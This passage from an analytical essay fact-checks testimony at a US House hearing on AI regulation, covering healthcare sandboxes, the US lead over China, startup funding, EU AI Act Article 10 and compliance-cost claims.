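Kak wanted "bright-line rules" that would take the worst products off the market, regardless of what their makers had disclosed. A ban on chatbots that sexually exploit children needs no model card, and it lasts as well as Bhargava's process rules because it regulates conduct rather than technology. Bans are harder to draft where the harm is a matter of degree. A rule against emotional dependence, for example, would have to distinguish an exploitative companion chatbot from one that a lonely adult finds helpful. Bhargava neither proposed bans nor argued against them.

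Bhargava and Kak were closer on disclosure. She wanted it along the whole supply chain, from the laboratory that builds a model to the business that uses it. She said large developers blame smaller firms for harms while withholding the information those firms need to prevent those harms. Under her proposal, the nursing company could provide the information about training that it otherwise could not. Heather objected to similar duties in Europe because they could expose trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones. That is a reason to limit what laboratories must pass on, but a startup needs to know a model's weaknesses more than how it was built. Bhargava could have made Kak's argument on behalf of startups, although it would have meant asking more of the laboratories his firm had invested in.

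### A sandbox for healthcare

When Diana Harshbarger asked Bhargava for successful examples of sandboxes, he instead proposed that government, companies and their investors watch AI healthcare products in use and work out from the results how to regulate them. His example was Hippocratic AI, one of his firm's investments, which is best known for AI agents that phone patients, for instance to check on them after they leave hospital.

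He said hospitals where nurses are overworked have 7% more deaths, and that at least 42% of nursing time goes to "remedial tasks" instead of treating patients. He gave no source for either figure.

The 7% resembles a well-known 2002 finding by Linda Aiken and colleagues, who studied surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days. If that is his source, he understated the result, because 7% is the difference for one extra patient per nurse. With eight patients per nurse instead of four, the odds would be about 31% higher (1.07⁴ ≈ 1.31). The study compared existing hospitals, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

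The 42% figure is plausible, but it depends on which tasks are counted. In a 2008 study of 36 American hospitals, Ann Hendrich and colleagues found that documentation took about 35% of the time nurses spent on nursing practice, and coordinating care took 21%. Nursing practice took a little over three quarters of their working time, so documentation took roughly 27% of their total time. Much of this work is necessary for treating patients safely, and software could not simply remove it.

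Neither figure shows that AI saves lives. Aiken's result concerns the number of patients per nurse, and software will not improve that number if hospitals use the time saved to employ fewer nurses. The time saved may also be small. Bhargava told John Joyce about AI scribes, which write up a clinician's notes. In a randomised trial of 238 physicians at UCLA, published in 2025, one such product cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with a control group and another made no significant difference, though newer products may do better.

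Bhargava also told Joyce that healthcare is "the toughest place" to make mistakes, and urged Congress to move faster because lives were at stake. A sandbox could address both concerns if it limited the number of patients and gave someone independent the power to stop the trial. He didn't propose either safeguard or say which rules the government would relax. Federal law already leaves much administrative health software outside medical-device regulation, so a note-taking tool might gain little from a sandbox. The investors he wanted among the observers would also have a financial stake in the result.

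The White House recommended sandboxes in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. General Catalyst's *America's AI Action Plan* presented the White House plan to founders as a guide to coming "regulatory tailwinds". That September, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply through the White House science office for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable up to a total of ten years. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they planned to limit them, much as General Catalyst asks its founders to do.

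Utah already had a sandbox. In January 2026 it announced a trial in which AI from Doctronic renews certain prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 in each class of medicine. The trial is close to what Bhargava described to Harshbarger, except that a state runs it and can relax only its own laws.

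## Startups, investment and the comparisons with Europe and China

Bhargava wanted light federal rules partly because he thought the country's position in AI depended on its startups. He made this argument across his answers to six members. He thought the American lead over China was small and owed more to startups and universities than to Big Tech. He argued that heavy regulation slows startups, as it had in Europe, so the United States should not regulate as Europe does.

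### How large the lead was

Russ Fulcher asked whether the United States was still ahead. Bhargava said it was, and that it had four or five leading laboratories to China's two, but he said many Chinese models were "85 to 90 percent of the way there". He did not say what the percentage measured.

Suppose the best American model answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly. A Chinese model with 85% of that score would get about 77 right. It would make more than twice as many mistakes, about 23 compared with 10, which would matter to a hospital. On an easier test, the two models might score almost equally.

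Most published measurements at the time showed a smaller gap than Bhargava's. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, compared the best model from each country on four common tests:

| Test | US lead at the end of 2023 (percentage points) | US lead at the end of 2024 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| Questions about images (MMMU) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
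| Mathematics (MATH) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 31.6 | 3.7 |

Some of these tests had become too easy to distinguish between the best models, so they probably understated the gap. The United States was much further ahead in computing power. In April 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the country had about 75% of the capacity in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China 15%. News From The States reported that Bhargava said China was close behind in computing power too, but in the official transcript he makes that comparison only for models.

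Measuring the lead in time may be more useful. Epoch AI later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones, and the leading American labs had stronger models that they had not released. Bhargava told Russell Fry that a company even a few months behind is behind "in a pretty large way". By that standard, the American lead was larger than he had suggested to Fulcher.

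On 20 November 2026, however, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, which companies can run and modify themselves. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), companies liked these models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk, and recommended building up American open models and keeping the Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

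General Catalyst invested in Airbnb. Bhargava's argument rests on the assumption that whatever helps startups also helps the country stay ahead of China. But a startup can save money by building on a Chinese model, and banning this might protect American developers while raising that startup's costs.

### Whether startups built it

Bhargava told Fulcher that the lead was "thanks to our startups, not to Big Tech". His examples were OpenAI, which few people had heard of before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic, which he said "spun out of ChatGPT". In fact, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

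The examples partly support him. In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google was already a large technology company when the current AI boom began. But as Bhargava mentioned to Laurel Lee, Google researchers published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's funding largely supports Kak's objection that newer AI firms depend on Big Tech. By the time of the hearing, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $3 billion. Both startups trained their models largely in their investors' data centres, so some of the money returned to the investors as payment for computing. Despite this dependence, Anthropic's models competed directly with Google's, and the company had two large suppliers to bargain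 with.

Anthropic has since gone public. It sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026 and was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). It can now raise money from the public to pay for computing, but it still has to buy chips and data-centre space from a small number of suppliers.

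Anthropic was hardly a typical startup in May 2025. It had raised $124 million in its first large funding round in 2021, and investors had recently valued it at $61.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford the lawyers that Bhargava said startups lacked. Their success is good evidence that new companies can overtake old ones, but weak evidence of how compliance costs affect a firm of ten people.

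### Computing power and universities

Diana Harshbarger asked about Stargate, a plan that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had announced in January 2025 to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. She also asked why it was misleading to cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof that computing power no longer mattered. DeepSeek had released its R1 model, also in January, and the R Street Institute described it as competing well with leading American models at a lower cost.

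Bhargava replied that much Chinese innovation had copied American technology and that the United States had to keep investing. He did not explain how DeepSeek's success was compatible with needing more computing power. The usual explanation is that a laboratory with more chips can use the same efficient method to build something even better. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money. American export controls on chips may therefore explain part of the lead that Bhargava credited to startups.

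He also said the United States had to "match" China in infrastructure and spending. American private investment in AI was already far higher, at $109.1 billion in 2024 compared with China's $9.3 billion, according to Heather's written statement, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (2025). But those figures exclude government money, and Heather told Cliff Bentz that China relies largely on public funding.

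Bhargava told Harshbarger that China could not replicate American universities and startups. DeepSeek casts some doubt on that claim. In a 2025 study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. American universities may still attract more foreign talent, but China can evidently train enough people at home to build a leading laboratory.

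### Article 10 and the missing auditors

Brett Guthrie asked Bhargava to name something in European regulation that went too far. Bhargava cited what he thought was Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which he said required a dataset to be "relevant, representative, free of errors, and complete". He said he had probably never seen a dataset free of errors in more than a decade in technology.

Bhargava had the right article, but his wording matches the European Commission's 2021 proposal almost exactly, not the final Act. His objection to that wording was a good one, and European legislators had already acted on it. The final Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. A developer of hiring software would have to look for errors and correct those it reasonably could, but would not break the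 law merely because one applicant's age was wrong.

Article 10 also covers only high-risk systems. The *SME Test AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, gives recruitment and access to credit as examples of high-risk uses, and lists transcription, accounting and scheduling as typical low-risk ones. Most accounting software would therefore not have to meet Article 10, although Heather had told Fry that companies building AI for accounting were among those the European approach would hold back.

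Article 10 did not yet apply when Bhargava testified. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has since agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay gives some support to critics who said Europe had legislated before it was ready.

Bhargava's other example came from his firm's investments. He told Lori Trahan that AI companies it had backed in Europe "were asked to audit three models", sent material to the auditors, waited more than a year and "never really heard back". He did not identify the companies, the country, the auditors or the law involved. Because he testified in May 2025, the wait must have begun before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so the Act's requirements cannot have been the original reason for the audits. Privacy law, medical-device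 rules or a customer's contract might have required them. His story is evidence that slow oversight can hurt a startup, but Congress could not tell from it which European rule to avoid.

### Two figures for the cost of compliance

Guthrie said that meeting just one of the AI Act's requirements cost €330,000, and Heather repeated the figure to Gabe Evans. It matches the upper end of an estimate that the Brussels think tank CEPS and its partners made for the European Commission. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) estimates that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Such a system is a company's documented procedures for controlling how it builds and checks a product.

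Only providers of high-risk AI systems need a quality management system, and CEPS assumed that about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. A company that already has a quality management system would pay less. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the cost out of their own assessment because they thought most companies making AI systems already had one. That is more likely to be true of a medical scanner manufacturer than of a new company, which would probably have to start from nothing. Guthrie's figure was therefore a plausible upper estimate for a startup building a high-risk product, although the final Act lets the smallest firms follow a simplified version of the requirement.

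The other figure was much less reliable. Thierer and Fry both cited a *Wall Street Journal* article, Fairless and Luhnow's *The Tech Industry Is Huge—and Europe's Share of It Is Very Small* (2025), for the claim that European businesses spend 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulations. The number matches one from a survey that Strand Partners conducted for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Fortune's *Two-tier AI economy is emerging between startups and corporations* (2025) shows that an AWS executive was already using the figure in February 2025, when the AI Act's first obligations were only starting to apply.

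AWS's *Building trust in AI* (2025) describes the 40% as businesses' own estimate of their "compliance-related costs". These could include the cost of security, tax and accounting systems that a company would need in any country. Without comparable answers from American businesses, the survey can't show how much of the cost is specific to Europe. AWS also has an interest in the result, because it sells to these businesses and is subject to European rules.

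### What European privacy law did to investment

Better evidence for Bhargava's view exists, but nobody cited it at the hearing. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in Europe and the United States before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. They estimated that the law reduced weekly deals in the EU by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%, relative to the United States. The study covered only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

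Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and colleagues found a similar effect on products in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by about half. Some of those apps may have been careless with personal data, in which case their loss was partly what legislators intended.

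Together the studies make it hard to argue that digital regulation does not hurt startups, but they do not show that the AI Act will have effects of the same size. The GDPR applies to almost any business that holds personal data, while the AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a minority of systems.

### What else holds Europe back

Trahan called the choice between digital innovation and regulation "a false choice". She attributed Europe's lack of a Google or an Apple more to other policies than to regulation, and asked Bhargava about skilled immigration, basic research and lenient bankruptcy laws. Her argument closely follows *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), an article by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford that the House Energy and Commerce Committee lists among the hearing's documents. Bradford blames Europe's divided market, shallow capital markets, harsh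 treatment of bankruptcy and weaker record of attracting foreign talent.

Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, long before the GDPR, so that law cannot explain why neither company was European. This supports Bradford's case, although the EU did have a weaker data protection law from 1995.

Even the article that Fry used against European regulation gives other causes. Fairless and Luhnow report that venture investment in European technology is a fifth of the American level, and that banks, which usually want collateral such as a building, still provide most business finance. They also mention cautious investors and strict labour laws. One Berlin founder who considered moving his AI startup to the United States complained about Germany's preoccupation with regulation, but he had also ended up in court when he tried to dismiss staff.

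Labour and bankruptcy laws are also regulation, so Trahan and the Republicans were partly arguing about different rules. Europe's laws may well hold back its startups, but many of the laws that do so have nothing to do with AI, and the United States could copy the AI Act's disclosure duties without adopting German employment law.

Bhargava largely conceded the point. He said a "plethora of factors" had held Europe back, "not solely regulation", and mentioned its 24 official languages. He still thought there was too much regulation in many cases, which is consistent with the GDPR research. But if other causes contributed, Europe's shortage of technology giants can't show how much harm regulation does by itself. His firm had also invested in Mistral, which three researchers founded in Paris in 2023 while the EU was negotiating the AI Act.

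He agreed with Trahan about immigration and said that immigrants or their children had founded 46% of Fortune 500 companies. The figure matches a 2024 count by the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, which found 230 such companies. Immigrants themselves founded about a fifth of the 500. The count includes companies as old as Procter & Gamble, which an Englishman and an Irishman started in 1837, so it is weak evidence about present-day visas. More relevantly, the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favours immigration, found in 2023 that immigrants had founded or co-founded 28 of 43 leading American AI companies.

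Bhargava told Trahan that General Catalyst had started in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because Harvard and MIT were nearby, and called funding for such institutions "extremely key". The Trump administration had frozen more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard the month before. The day after the hearing, it tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, but a judge blocked the move. That September it put a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas. If Bhargava was right about where the American advantage comes from, these decisions threatened it at least as directly as a disclosure law would. Kak was the only witness to raise research cuts, telling Bentz of $4 billion in cuts at the National Institutes of Health.

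### Speed and returns

Fry asked what would happen if the United States adopted Europe's approach. Bhargava, with about three seconds left, answered that the country could not risk falling behind because models were changing so quickly.

How much a delay matters depends on what a company can do while it waits. Suppose a company needs six months to build each model and faces a two-month review before release. If its engineers start on the next model during the review, every release comes two months late, but the delay doesn't grow. If they have to wait for the result, the company releases three models every two years instead of four. Rules that let development continue during a review would therefore meet much of Bhargava's concern. Disclosure requirements need not involve waiting for approval.

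The risk he raised of driving innovation abroad is real for research, which a company can move. It is smaller for sales, because a company that moves abroad must still follow American rules to sell to Americans. Heather complained that the EU AI Act reaches American companies in the same way.

Bentz was worried about how AI companies would earn back the billions they were spending. He suspected they would exploit consumers to do it, and asked whether there was a better way to pay for AI. Bhargava said the free market would direct money to where it had the most effect. He said AI could automate, for example, 80% of bookkeeping, 50% of some call-centre tasks and 20% of advanced accounting. He expected AI to create $15 trillion to $20 trillion in value over the next few decades.

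This partly answered Bentz, since a company that sells bookkeeping software to businesses does not need to exploit anyone's attention, but it did not address companies that profit from doing so. The examples were also the kind of service business that General Catalyst was buying and automating.

Bhargava gave no source for the figures. The total resembles a well-known estimate from the accounting firm PwC, which Heather cited, that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. But PwC's figure was for additional output in 2030 alone, and Bhargava was talking about decades.

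His bookkeeping figure is harder to support. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie found in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025) that accountants using AI moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to other work and closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. Newer models can probably do more, but the share of tasks that software could perform doesn't reliably predict how much work a business will soon hand over to it, because someone still has to check the accounts.
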